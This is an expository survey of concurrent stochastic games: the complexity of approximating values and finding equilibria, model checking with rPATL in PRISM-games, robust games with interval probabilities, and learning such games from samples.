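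Asadi and Chatterjee removed the oracle in November 2026. They first replace the limit average with a discounted objective, normalised to the scale of a single reward. The discount factor has to be extremely close to 1, but it can have the form $\gamma = 1 - 2^{-2^B}$ for some $B$ polynomial in the size of the game.

Floating-point numbers are unsuitable for exact calculations with such a factor, because $1 - 2^{-2^B}$ has $2^B$ binary digits. Asadi and Chatterjee instead write each number as a sum of positive and negative powers of 2, with the exponents in binary, so $1 - 2^{-2^B}$ has two terms. Polynomial-time algorithms can add, subtract, multiply and compare numbers in this form exactly.

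A certificate contains a memoryless strategy for each player and bounds on what these strategies guarantee. When player 1's strategy $\sigma_1$ is fixed, player 2 faces an MDP. Let $T_{\sigma_1}$ be the right-hand side of its Bellman equation, with a minimum because player 2 wants to keep the payoff low. If a list of numbers $L$ satisfies

$$L(s) \le (T_{\sigma_1} L)(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

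then applying $T_{\sigma_1}$ again and again never lowers any entry. The lists converge to the value of the MDP, so $\sigma_1$ guarantees player 1 at least $L(s)$. One application of $T_{\sigma_1}$ is enough to check this, even though value iteration might take a doubly exponential number of steps to get close to the limit. An upper bound $U$ for player 2's strategy works the same way. If $L$ and $U$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, either list solves the approximation problem.

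The hard part of the proof is showing that short lists $L$ and $U$ always exist, because rounding down the exact values can violate the inequality. Suppose a state with value 0.3 leads with equal probability to states with values 0.2 and 0.4, ignoring discounting. Rounding down to multiples of 0.25 turns 0.3 into 0.25, but turns 0.2 and 0.4 into 0 and 0.25, whose average is only 0.125.

Asadi and Chatterjee instead set $L(s) = f(v(s))$, where $v$ is the list of exact values of the MDP and $f$ is an increasing, convex function with $f(x) \le x$. For every action $b$ of player 2, this gives

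$$f(v(s)) \le f\Bigl((1-\gamma)\,r(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b)\,v(s')\Bigr) \le (1-\gamma)\,r(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b)\,f(v(s')).$$

The second step holds because a convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values. So any such $f$ gives a valid lower bound. They build $f$ from straight segments that meet at the values of the states, and round the rise of each segment to a few significant digits. The slopes are all between $1 - \varepsilon/2$ and 1 and increase slightly from left to right, enough to keep $f$ convex after rounding.

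These certificates put the gap problem in NP ∩ coNP for both reachability and limit averages, so the 2004 claim was correct despite its incorrect proof. The approximation problem is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A problem in TFNP cannot be NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. However, being in TFNP does not give us a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the certificate.

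### Games that do arithmetic

Asadi and Chatterjee also showed that the decision problem is at least as hard as PosSLP. In PosSLP, the input is a program that starts from 0 and 1 and repeatedly adds, subtracts or multiplies earlier results, and the task is to decide whether the last number is positive. Starting from 2 and squaring $k$ times gives $2^{2^k}$, so a short program can produce a number far too long to write out. SQRT-SUM reduces to PosSLP.

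The proof builds games that carry out such programs. Every play ends in a win or a loss for player 1. The proof assigns each state $s$ the number $2\,\mathrm{val}(s) - 1$, which is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss under optimal play. Swapping both the players' roles and the wins and losses reverses the sign of this number. A state that leads to two others with equal probability has the average of their numbers.

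Multiplication needs simultaneous choices. If two states have the numbers $x$ and $y$, the following matrix game has the value $xy/8$:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $(2 + x - y)/4$ | $(-2 + x + y)/4$ |
| **Bottom** | $(-2 - x - y)/4$ | $(2 - x + y)/4$ |

The top left entry, for example, stands for winning immediately with probability 1/2, moving to the state with number $x$ with probability 1/4, and moving to a sign-reversed copy of the other state with probability 1/4. The entries on one diagonal are never negative and those on the other are never positive, so the value of the matrix is the difference between the diagonals' products, which is $xy/4$, divided by the difference between their sums, which is 2.

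All of these numbers lie between −1 and 1, but the program's results can be enormous, so Asadi and Chatterjee represent each result as the ratio of two states' numbers. Comparing the value of the numerator's state with 1/2 then gives the sign of the final result. The problem remains this hard even if all transitions are deterministic and each player has only two actions.

For the upper bound, they prove that the decision problem is in both ∃ℝ and co-∃ℝ. A problem is in ∃ℝ if it reduces to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and in co-∃ℝ if checking that the answer is "no" reduces to such a question. Both classes lie within PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The previous upper bound for limit averages was PSPACE.

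If the value differs from $\alpha$, it differs by at least some doubly exponentially small number $\eta$, so the proof only needs to compare a very accurate discounted value with $\alpha - \eta/2$. A few equations can define such a small number by repeated squaring: $y_1 = 1/2$, $y_2 = y_1^2$, $y_3 = y_2^2$ and so on.

### Turn-based and discounted games

MDPs are much easier. The optimal values of a discounted MDP are the smallest numbers that satisfy

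$$V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

so a linear program finds them. This does not carry over to turn-based games, where the equation contains a maximum in some states and a minimum in others.

Value iteration solves turn-based games and approximates the values of discounted concurrent ones, but the number of iterations grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 1 - 2^{-50}$, which takes only about 50 binary digits to write, this means more than $10^{15}$ iterations. Faster methods use the fact that Shapley's operator $T$ brings any two lists of numbers closer together. In the state where a list $V$ is furthest from the true values, applying $T$ must move the entry toward its true value, because otherwise $TV$ would be no closer than $V$. The difficulty is identifying this state when the true values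 are unknown.

In 2026, Feodorov and Haslebacher gave the first deterministic algorithm for turn-based reachability games that runs in less than exponential time, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*. In October 2026, Soleymani and Farina's *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* reduced the time to quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input's length. Their algorithm keeps a range for each state that contains its true value. In each round, it works out which end of each range it can safely move inwards, and shortens the range by one eighth.

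Soleymani and Farina also noted what a polynomial algorithm for such fixed points would achieve. It would solve turn-based stochastic games exactly and approximate the values of Shapley's discounted games, both in polynomial time. At the end of November, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, proved that such an algorithm exists, using a construction that OpenAI had released a few days earlier. They use it as a step towards a different theorem and do not mention these consequences, but the two papers together imply them. (Asadi and Chatterjee's paper from the same month still lists a polynomial algorithm for turn-based games as an open problem.)

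In their main theorem, Lu and colleagues show how to compute exact values and optimal strategies for turn-based limit-average games with a fixed number of states in which chance moves. The number of arithmetic operations does not depend on the size of the rewards or on the probabilities.

| Model | Exact solution | Approximate values |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Turn-based, two-player zero-sum | Polynomial | Polynomial |
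| Concurrent, discounted | At least as hard as SQRT-SUM | Polynomial |
| Concurrent, reachability or limit average | In ∃ℝ ∩ co-∃ℝ, at least as hard as PosSLP | In TFNP |

The new algorithm does not cover the approximation problem in the last row. Its running time is polynomial in the number of digits of the discount factor, but replacing a limit average with a discounted sum can require a discount factor with exponentially many digits.

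### Equilibria of discounted games

Every discounted game has a memoryless equilibrium, but finding one is probably hard even in one-shot games. With two players, finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution because a path that starts somewhere in a finite graph must also end somewhere. But the graph is too large to write out, and following the path may take exponentially many steps. With three or more players, finding an exact equilibrium is complete for FIXP, the class of problems that ask for an exact fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima.

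As Hansen and Nie recount, adding states does not raise these upper bounds. Finding a memoryless ε-equilibrium of a discounted CSG is in PPAD, and finding an exact one is in FIXP.

Finding a memoryless ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in turn-based games with two players, although turn-based games with only one state are trivial because a single player makes every choice. Hansen and Nie gave a simpler proof of this hardness in 2025, which applies to every $\varepsilon$ below $(3 - 2\sqrt2)/288 \approx 0.0006$ if all rewards are between 0 and 1.

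They also proved that finding an exact memoryless equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game is in PPAD, and therefore PPAD-complete. Their proof used a description of PPAD as the problem of finding fixed points of functions built from addition, subtraction, maxima, minima and multiplication by constants. Expected payoffs do not fit this description directly, because they involve products of unknown probabilities and unknown values.

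With two players, this problem can be avoided. In the game of Zinkevich and colleagues, player 1's value in state 2 determines how player 2 mixes there. One can therefore search for suitable values without using the probabilities, then compute the probabilities from those values.

This shortcut fails with three players because one player's probabilities have to produce the right values for both of the others at once. As a result, exact equilibria can require irrational probabilities. Hansen and Nie show that finding an exact equilibrium in a four-player turn-based game is at least as hard as SQRT-SUM.

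### Equilibria with prescribed payoffs

Some equilibria are bad for everyone, so a designer may want to know whether a better one exists. The constrained existence problem is to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player $i$'s expected payoff is between two given numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$. In the channel game, for example, we might ask whether there is an equilibrium in which each user delivers a message with probability at least 0.9.

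Michael Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak proved in 2011 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every game. Their proof uses two-counter machines, simple programs that can increase two counters, decrease them and test whether they are zero. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it eventually halts. Ummels and Wojtczak turn each program into a game with prescribed payoffs, so that answering the question about equilibria would also determine whether the program halts. Players can reproduce the program's computation because their strategies may depend on arbitrarily long histories.

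The problem is undecidable even for turn-based games with ten players. Henzinger and Thejaswini observe that the games in the proof are also stopping games. Stopping games have no maximum length, so they can still encode computations of any length. The problem remains undecidable if we either rule out chance moves or require the players to use pure strategies. It is known to be decidable only when both restrictions apply, in which case it is in PSPACE.

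The problem also becomes decidable if only memoryless strategies are allowed, but it is then ∃ℝ-complete. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini, 2025) gives an algorithm for an approximate version in turn-based games. If a memoryless equilibrium with the prescribed payoffs exists, the algorithm finds a memoryless $\varepsilon$-equilibrium whose payoffs are within $\varepsilon$ of the prescribed range. It guesses the strategies in floating-point form, then uses an NP oracle to check whether any player can gain too much by deviating.

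Asadi and colleagues also prove that the yes-or-no version of this approximate problem is NP-hard, unlike approximating the value of a zero-sum game, which is in TFNP. They construct a five-player game in which every exact memoryless equilibrium with the prescribed payoffs uses doubly exponentially small probabilities.

Forbidding memory can rule out the equilibria that a designer wants. Henzinger and Thejaswini point out that a memoryless robot has to behave the same way every time it returns to a place. The designer can build memory into the states, but this makes the game much larger.

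### An algorithm that allows memory

In July 2026, Henzinger and Thejaswini gave the first algorithm for the approximate problem that does not restrict the players' memory. It applies to stopping games with payoffs in terminal states. The algorithm decides whether an equilibrium with payoffs in the prescribed range exists or there is not even an ε-equilibrium with payoffs within $\varepsilon$ of that range, assuming that one of the two is true.

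It relies on the earlier bound for stopping games: with $N$ non-terminal states and smallest transition probability $p_{\min}$, the game lasts more than $KN$ steps with probability at most $(1 - p_{\min}^N)^K$. The players can therefore follow an equilibrium for the first $KN$ steps and a memoryless profile after that. If $R$ is the largest payoff in size and $K$ satisfies

$$(1 - p_{\min}^N)^K \le \frac{\varepsilon}{8R},$$

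this changes the payoffs and the possible gains from deviating by only a small amount. For $N = 10$, $p_{\min} = 1/2$, $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the smallest such $K$ is 6,842, so the players use memory for 68,420 steps.

There are too many strategies of this length to list, so the algorithm records just two numbers for each player $i$: the expected payoff $u_i$ from following the profile, and the highest expected payoff $d_i$ the player could get by deviating. Henzinger and Thejaswini call this list the characteristic vector of the profile. The profile is an ε-equilibrium exactly when $d_i \le u_i + \varepsilon$ for every player. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has $u_i = 3$ and $d_i = 5$ for both players, and mutual defection has $u_i = d_i = 1$.

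The algorithm works backwards. It starts with the characteristic vectors of memoryless profiles and adds one step at a time at the beginning of the game. Suppose that the players choose their actions in state $s$ with probabilities $\alpha_j(a_j)$, and that after joint action $a$ and next state $s'$ they continue with a profile whose vector has the entries $u_i^{a,s'}$ and $d_i^{a,s'}$. The new entries are

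$$u_i = \sum_a \Bigl(\prod_j \alpha_j(a_j)\Bigr) \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\,u_i^{a,s'},$$

$$d_i = \max_{a_i} \sum_{a_{-i}} \Bigl(\prod_{j \ne i} \alpha_j(a_j)\Bigr) \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\,d_i^{a,s'}.$$

The continuation can depend on the joint action, so this covers threats. For example, players about to play the stag hunt can plan to hunt the stag if everyone followed the plan in the previous step, and hares if someone did not.

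There are infinitely many possible vectors, so the algorithm divides the space that contains them into small cubes and tracks which cubes it can reach. The cubes are small enough that the rounding errors of all the steps add up to at most $\varepsilon/2$. The running time is exponential in the size of the game but polynomial in the number of digits of $\varepsilon$. Allowing only the probabilities 0 and 1 at each step adapts the algorithm to pure equilibria.

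Henzinger and Thejaswini also prove that the approximate problem is PSPACE-hard, even for turn-based stopping games and for pure equilibria. This leaves a gap between PSPACE and exponential time.

### Players who look only at extremes

The problem becomes easier if the players do not care about average payoffs. In an extreme risk-sensitive equilibrium, each player is either a pessimist, who judges a strategy profile by the lowest payoff that has positive probability, or an optimist, who judges it by the highest. No player can do better by changing strategy alone.

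Such equilibria can still require both memory and randomisation. For example, in a game based on one by Henzinger and Thejaswini, two pessimists each show heads or tails. If the coins differ, the game ends and both get 2. If both show heads, the game either ends with payoffs (2, 1) or restarts, with equal probability. If both show tails, it either ends with (1, 2) or restarts. Either player can also end the game with (0, 0) instead of showing a coin.

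In one equilibrium, the worst possible payoff is exactly 1 for each player. In the first round, each player tosses a coin to choose which side to show. If both show heads and the game starts again, player 2 has risked getting 1, and it is player 1's turn to take that risk. Player 1 then shows tails for certain while player 2 tosses a coin. If player 1 shows heads instead and the game starts again, player 2 notices and ends it with payoffs (0, 0). If the first match is on tails, the roles are reversed. Once both players have taken the risk, they show different sides and get 2 each.

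If the players tossed coins in every round, player 1 could guarantee a payoff of 2 by always showing heads. If player 2 always showed heads, player 1 could guarantee 2 by showing tails. So the players need memory to keep track of who still has to take a risk, and randomisation to make that risk unavoidable.

Henzinger and Thejaswini prove that such bookkeeping needs little memory. If a stopping game with $p$ players has an extreme risk-sensitive equilibrium with the prescribed payoffs, it has one that uses at most $p + (p^2+1)\,|G|$ memory states, where $|G|$ is the length of the game's description. A certificate can therefore list the memory states, the actions that each player might take in them, and the rules for moving between them. It can omit the exact probabilities, because checking the equilibrium only requires finding out which terminal states the players can reach with positive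 probability or with certainty. The constrained existence problem for these equilibria is therefore in NP. It is NP-complete, as it is for turn-based games, so simultaneous moves do not put it in a harder complexity class.

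## What are the state labels for, and how are properties checked?

A designer who models a system as a game usually has a specific question, such as whether a robot can reach its goal without crashing. In probabilistic model checking, a program answers such questions automatically from the model and a precisely stated property. The labels in a CSG let the designer state the property without naming any states. In the channel game, "reach DR or DD" and "reach a state labelled $\mathit{sent}_1$" mean the same thing. But if we add a third user or more energy, we would have to change the list of states in the first version, while the second would still work.

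Writing such a list is impractical for a larger game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues study a game in which two robots swap corners of a square grid. When the grid has 24 cells per side, the game has 330,626 states. Three labels are enough to express properties of this game: $\mathit{goal}_1$ and $\mathit{goal}_2$ for states in which the corresponding robot has arrived, and $\mathit{crash}$ for states in which both robots are in the same cell.

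### Formulas about two robots

The properties are formulas of a logic called rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards). Here is one about the robots:

$$\langle\langle \mathit{rbt}_1 \rangle\rangle\, \mathrm{P}_{\max=?}\,[\,\neg\mathit{crash}\ \,\mathrm{U}^{\le 10}\ \mathit{goal}_1\,]$$

This formula stands for the highest probability with which robot 1 can guarantee to reach its goal within 10 steps without crashing first, whatever robot 2 does. The double brackets contain a coalition, a group of players who act as one. U means "until", so there must be no crash until robot 1 arrives. Without the superscript, there would be no deadline. Replacing "$\max=?$" with "$\ge 0.9$" gives a statement that is true in some states and false in others, instead of a number.

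The letter R stands for an expected reward and F for "eventually". If a reward structure $c$ gives 1 in every state labelled $\mathit{crash}$, the formula

$$\langle\langle \mathit{rbt}_2 \rangle\rangle\, \mathrm{R}^{c}_{\le 1.5}\,[\,\mathrm{F}\ \mathit{goal}_2\,]$$

means that robot 2 can keep the expected number of crashes before it reaches its goal to at most 1.5, whatever robot 1 does.

Both formulas treat the other robot as an enemy. A third kind gives each side its own objective:

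$$\langle\langle \mathit{rbt}_1 : \mathit{rbt}_2 \rangle\rangle_{\max \ge 2}\,(\,\mathrm{P}[\,\mathrm{F}\ \mathit{goal}_1\,] + \mathrm{P}[\,\neg\mathit{crash}\ \,\mathrm{U}^{\le 10}\ \mathit{goal}_2\,]\,)$$

The formula is true if the two probabilities add up to at least 2 in a social-welfare equilibrium. This is an equilibrium from every state, with the highest total payoff among all such equilibria. Since no probability exceeds 1, both robots must be certain to succeed. If the objectives are costs, such as the number of steps, the formula uses the equilibrium with the lowest total. For objectives without a deadline, the definition uses ε-equilibria, because exact ones may not exist. As in the prisoner's dilemma, even the best equilibrium can be worse than what the players could achieve together.

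"Until" also simplifies the channel game when the users compete to deliver first. When we put payoffs in terminal states, we had to split DD into three states to record who was first. Kwiatkowska and colleagues instead give user 1 the objective $\neg\mathit{sent}_2\ \mathrm{U}\ \mathit{sent}_1$ and user 2 the objective $\neg\mathit{sent}_1\ \mathrm{U}\ \mathit{sent}_2$. Both objectives are true if the messages get through in the same slot.

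### Turning coalitions into players

For a coalition $C$, the coalition game $G^C$ has the same states and labels as the original game $G$, but only two players. Player 1 acts for the members of $C$, and player 2 acts for everyone else. An action of player 1 consists of one available action for each member. If three users are ready to transmit, the coalition of users 1 and 2 has four actions: both transmit, only user 1 transmits, only user 2 transmits, or both wait. A formula $\langle\langle C\rangle\rangle\mathrm{P}_{\ge q}[\psi]$ is true in state $s$ if player 1 has a strategy in $G^C$ that makes $\psi$ true with probability at least $q$ against every strategy of player 2.

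Player 1 can use any distribution over these combined actions, which amounts to assuming that the members share a coin that their opponents cannot see. Without a shared coin, the two robots at the sliding door can guarantee success with probability only 1/3 instead of 1. A formula that requires a success probability of 0.9 is therefore true in the coalition game, although two robots that randomize separately could not achieve it.

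If the opponent at the door had to reveal a strategy in advance, the robots could both choose whichever side was more likely to be open, and they would eventually succeed with probability 1 without any coin. The opponent therefore cannot keep their probability of success below 1, although the robots can guarantee only 1/3. Because these probabilities differ, the game has no value. Linear programming also no longer finds the probability that the robots can guarantee.

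The value of the coalition game is an upper bound on what the members can guarantee when acting separately against opponents who coordinate perfectly. Treating the coalition as a single player makes no difference if it has a pure optimal strategy, since each member can then carry out their own part. Such a strategy always exists for reachability in turn-based games.

When players are merged into two coalitions, an equilibrium only guarantees that neither coalition as a whole can gain by changing its strategy, so a single member might still prefer a different strategy.

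### Checking a guarantee

The algorithm works through a formula from the inside out. It first finds the states that carry each label, then uses these sets to evaluate the larger parts of the formula. For a coalition that wants $\phi_1\ \mathrm{U}^{\le k}\ \phi_2$, it computes the value $V_n(s)$ with $n$ steps left, for $n = 0, 1, \dots, k$:

$$V_n(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_2 \text{ is true in } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise, if } \phi_1 \text{ is false in } s \text{ or } n = 0,\\ \mathrm{val}(Z) & \text{in all other cases.} \end{cases}$$

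$Z$ is the matrix game whose entries are the expected values of $V_{n-1}$ at the next state. This backward induction gives the exact answer for every bounded number of steps.

Suppose that user 2 in the channel game is a jammer who only wants to stop user 1, and that $q = 1/2$. We want to know $\langle\langle \mathit{usr}_1\rangle\rangle\mathrm{P}_{\max=?}[\mathrm{F}^{\le k}\ \mathit{sent}_1]$. The value is 1 in DR and DD, 0 in FF, and 1 in RD if at least one slot is left. In RR with $n \ge 2$ slots left, the matrix game is:

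| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 transmits** | 1/2 | 1 |
| **User 1 waits** | 1 | $V_{n-1}(\mathrm{RR})$ |

In the last slot, waiting is worth nothing, so user 1 transmits and $V_1(\mathrm{RR}) = 1/2$. Solving the matrix games one after another gives:

| Slots left | Value in RR | User 1's probability of transmitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 1/2 |
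| 3 | 0.833 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1/4 |
| $n$ | $1 - 1/(2n)$ | $1/n$ |

Without a deadline, the program keeps increasing $n$ until the values almost stop changing. This method, called value iteration, can stop too early. In this example, the relative change first falls below one in a million when $n$ is about 700, but the value is still 0.0007 too low. The program can avoid this error by first analysing the game's graph to find all states with value 0 or 1. If every message that got through were then lost with probability 0.1, the value would be 0.9, so the graph analysis would not help and the iteration would stop about 0.0006 too low. Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that their stopping rule guarantees no particular accuracy.

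The example also shows that the algorithm's result can differ from the definition's. Without a deadline, the value in RR is 1, but no strategy of user 1 succeeds with certainty, just as in hide-or-run. The formula $\langle\langle \mathit{usr}_1\rangle\rangle\mathrm{P}_{\ge 1}[\mathrm{F}\ \mathit{sent}_1]$ is therefore false by definition, but the algorithm returns true because it compares the value with the bound.

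Value iteration from 0 can also give wrong expected rewards when some rewards are zero. Suppose a robot wants to use as little energy as possible before it reaches its charger. It can stand still, which uses no energy, or move to the charger, which uses 1 unit. Never arriving counts as infinite energy use, so the right answer is 1. But value iteration from 0 stays at 0, because standing still for one more step never adds to the total. The program therefore runs value iteration twice. The first run replaces all zero rewards with a small positive amount, which gives an upper bound. The second run starts from this bound and uses the true rewards.

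### Checking an equilibrium

If the two coalitions have different goals, each state has a bimatrix game, with a payoff for each coalition in every cell. The program finds all the equilibria of this game, picks one with the highest total payoff, and uses its two payoffs as the values of the state. Once one coalition's outcome can no longer change, that coalition loses nothing by helping the other, so the rest of the game is an MDP in which both work towards the remaining objective.

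Finding all equilibria takes the most time. The program writes the conditions for an equilibrium as logical and arithmetic constraints and passes them to a solver. In tests on random games, this step took 0.4 seconds when each player had 8 actions, 46 seconds with 12 and 40 minutes with 16.

Choosing the best equilibrium at each step does not always produce the best equilibrium overall. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma once and then the stag hunt three times. The best equilibrium of the last three rounds is to hunt stags, which gives each player 12. This doesn't depend on the first round, so both players defect in that round and the algorithm returns 13 each. But the players could agree to cooperate in the first round, and then hunt stags if both cooperated and hares otherwise. Each would get $3 + 12 = 15$, and a player who defected would get only $5 + 9 = 14$. The algorithm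 misses this equilibrium because it computes only one continuation for each state and step. Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove that their method finds an equilibrium, but they infer from the choices at each step that its total is the highest, and this inference fails here.

The algorithms also need some assumptions when there is no deadline:

| | Fixed number of steps | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Opposed goals** | Exact values | Approximate values. If some rewards are negative, play must be certain to move from those states to the target or to a region without rewards. |
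| **Different goals** | An exact equilibrium | An ε-equilibrium with approximate values. Whatever the players do, each objective must be settled with probability 1. |

Without these conditions, the values can oscillate forever. The channel game violates the condition for different goals, because both users can wait forever. A rule that ends the game after some number of slots would fix this. If only one of the two objectives has a deadline, the program adds a step counter to the state and treats both objectives as having no deadline. For the robots on an 8-by-8 grid with a 16-step deadline, the counter increases the number of states from 3,970 to 67,525.

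### Robots and investors

Version 3.0 of PRISM-games implements these algorithms. In the robot example, each move has a 25% chance of going in a neighbouring direction because of obstacles. The table compares the probability of arriving without a crash, with no deadline, when robot 1 has to allow for robot 2's worst behaviour and when both follow a social-welfare equilibrium.

| Grid | Robot 1's guarantee | Each robot in the equilibrium |
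|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.912 | 1 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.939 | 1 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.958 | 1 |

With a deadline, the two robots can fare less equally at equilibrium. On a grid with an odd number of cells per side, two robots that follow the diagonal meet in the middle. If there is just enough time for the diagonal, both take it anyway. With slightly more time, one takes the diagonal and the other goes around. Neither gains by switching, because the first would give up the shorter route and the second would probably crash. On the 24-by-24 grid with a 24-step deadline, PRISM-games took about 4 minutes to find robot 1's guarantee and 29 minutes to find the equilibrium.

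In the second case study, simultaneous choice changes the best strategy and the expected profit. Two investors decide each month whether to cash in their shares, and a market can bar them from doing so, though not in the first month or twice in a row. If both cash in during the same month, their profits fall. Investor 1 wants to maximise expected profit over three months against the other two players. In a turn-based model, where the investors choose in turn and the market chooses last, the best strategy is to invest in the first month, for an expected profit of 3.75. In the concurrent model, investor 1 can guarantee an expected profit of about 4.33 by investing in the first month with probability 0.49 and usually waiting no longer than the second. Investor 2 cannot see investor 1's choice in advance, so it cannot be sure of acting in the same month.

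With a single investor, the two models gave the same profit, because the market could work out the best time to invest without seeing the investor's choice. For two investors over 48 months, the concurrent game has almost 2 million states, and PRISM-games took 53 minutes to solve it.

The largest model in the paper has over 3 million states and took less than two hours, but its players rarely have more than one action. When players have a choice in almost every state, the models that finish within the two-hour limit have up to hundreds of thousands of states for opposed goals and tens of thousands for different goals.

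### More than two coalitions

Kwiatkowska and colleagues first restricted their equilibrium formulas to two coalitions because this case is easier to solve, and extended the method to more coalitions in a later paper. With two players, once we know which actions each of them uses, the conditions for an equilibrium are linear, since player 1's expected payoff from an action is a weighted sum of player 2's action probabilities. With three players, that payoff contains products of player 2's and player 3's probabilities. The general algorithms therefore rely on nonlinear programming and require a lot of computation, as He and Parker note.

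### Uncertain transition probabilities

He and Parker extend these algorithms to their games, which have intervals in place of exact transition probabilities. When the players' goals are opposed, they add a player called nature, who chooses the probabilities after each joint action and always plays against player 1. Nature and player 2 form a coalition, so the result is an ordinary two-player CSG. Its value is the same if nature has to choose before the players do.

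The program doesn't need to build this larger game. For each joint action, it gives every possible next state its minimum probability, then assigns the rest to the states with the lowest values first. In the game against the jammer, if $q$ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, nature picks 0.4, and user 1's guarantee with two slots left falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

Equilibria are harder because a robust equilibrium must be an equilibrium for all possible probabilities. A game may have no robust equilibrium even if it has an equilibrium for each choice of probabilities. Suppose a player can choose between an action that succeeds with probability 0.5 and one that succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Neither action, nor any mixture of them, is best in every case. A player who chooses each with probability 1/2 can gain at most 0.05 by switching, so this strategy is a robust ε-equilibrium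 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ but not for $\varepsilon = 0$.

When the players have different goals, the program treats nature as an opponent that makes their total payoff as low as possible. It finds the equilibria against this opponent, then discards any in which a player could gain too much by deviating under some other choice of probabilities. If none are left, it stops without an answer.

He and Parker tested the method on existing PRISM-games models, mostly with a margin of 0.01 on either side of each uncertain probability. For opposed goals, checking took at most about twice as long as with exact probabilities, and the program handled models with over 2 million states. The slowdown was much greater for different goals. For two robots on a 12-by-12 grid with a 12-step deadline, the time rose from 9 seconds to 48 minutes. The sum of their success probabilities in the equilibrium fell from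 0.49 to 0.40, since small errors at each step add up along a path.

### Learning a game from samples

The ranges can be learned from repeated play. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) gives an algorithm for two-player games. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) A central learner controls both players during training. It knows the states, actions, rewards and possible transitions, but not the transition probabilities.

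The learner plays the game many times and counts what happens after each joint action in each state. It uses these counts to estimate each distribution, and surrounds each estimate with a region that very probably contains the true distribution. The regions shrink as the counts grow. To collect the data, the learner solves an MDP that rewards it for reaching any pair of state and joint action it has not tried often enough. It assumes the worst probabilities within the regions when solving this MDP. When all the regions are small enough, it looks for a robust ε-equilibrium of the resulting game.

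With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the algorithm either returns an ε-equilibrium of the true game or correctly reports that no exact memoryless equilibrium exists. The total payoff of a returned ε-equilibrium is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best exact memoryless equilibrium, if there is one. An exact memoryless equilibrium may not exist because a deadline makes the best action depend on the time left, or because the game has no exact equilibrium at all. The guarantee relies on a solver that finds a robust ε-equilibrium whenever one exists.

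Up to logarithmic factors, the number of sampled plays is at most proportional to

$$\frac{R^2 H^4 |S|^2 |A|}{p\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $R$ is the largest reward, $H$ is the number of steps, $|A|$ is the number of joint actions, and $p$ is the worst-case probability of reaching the combination of state and joint action that is hardest to reach. In experiments, the number of plays grew roughly like $H^{3.9}$ and $1/\varepsilon^{2.1}$, close to the bound, but only like $|S|^{1.4}$.

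Even tiny games need a lot of data. For $R = 1$, $H = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the learner stops only when no estimated distribution can differ from the true one by more than a total of 0.011 across all next states. In a game with four states and four joint actions, this takes over half a million visits to each uncertain combination of state and joint action, and the whole run took 5.9 million plays. Careful exploration matters most when some states are hard to reach. In a game with delayed rewards, the learner needed 43 million plays, compared with 730 million when it chose joint actions at random.

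In all ten runs on one test game without an exact memoryless equilibrium, the algorithm correctly reported that none exists. Hide-or-run has none either, but there the algorithm returned an ε-equilibrium in which player 1 hides with probability 0.999. This is consistent with the guarantee, under which a report that no exact equilibrium exists is reliable, but the algorithm does not have to report this for every such game.
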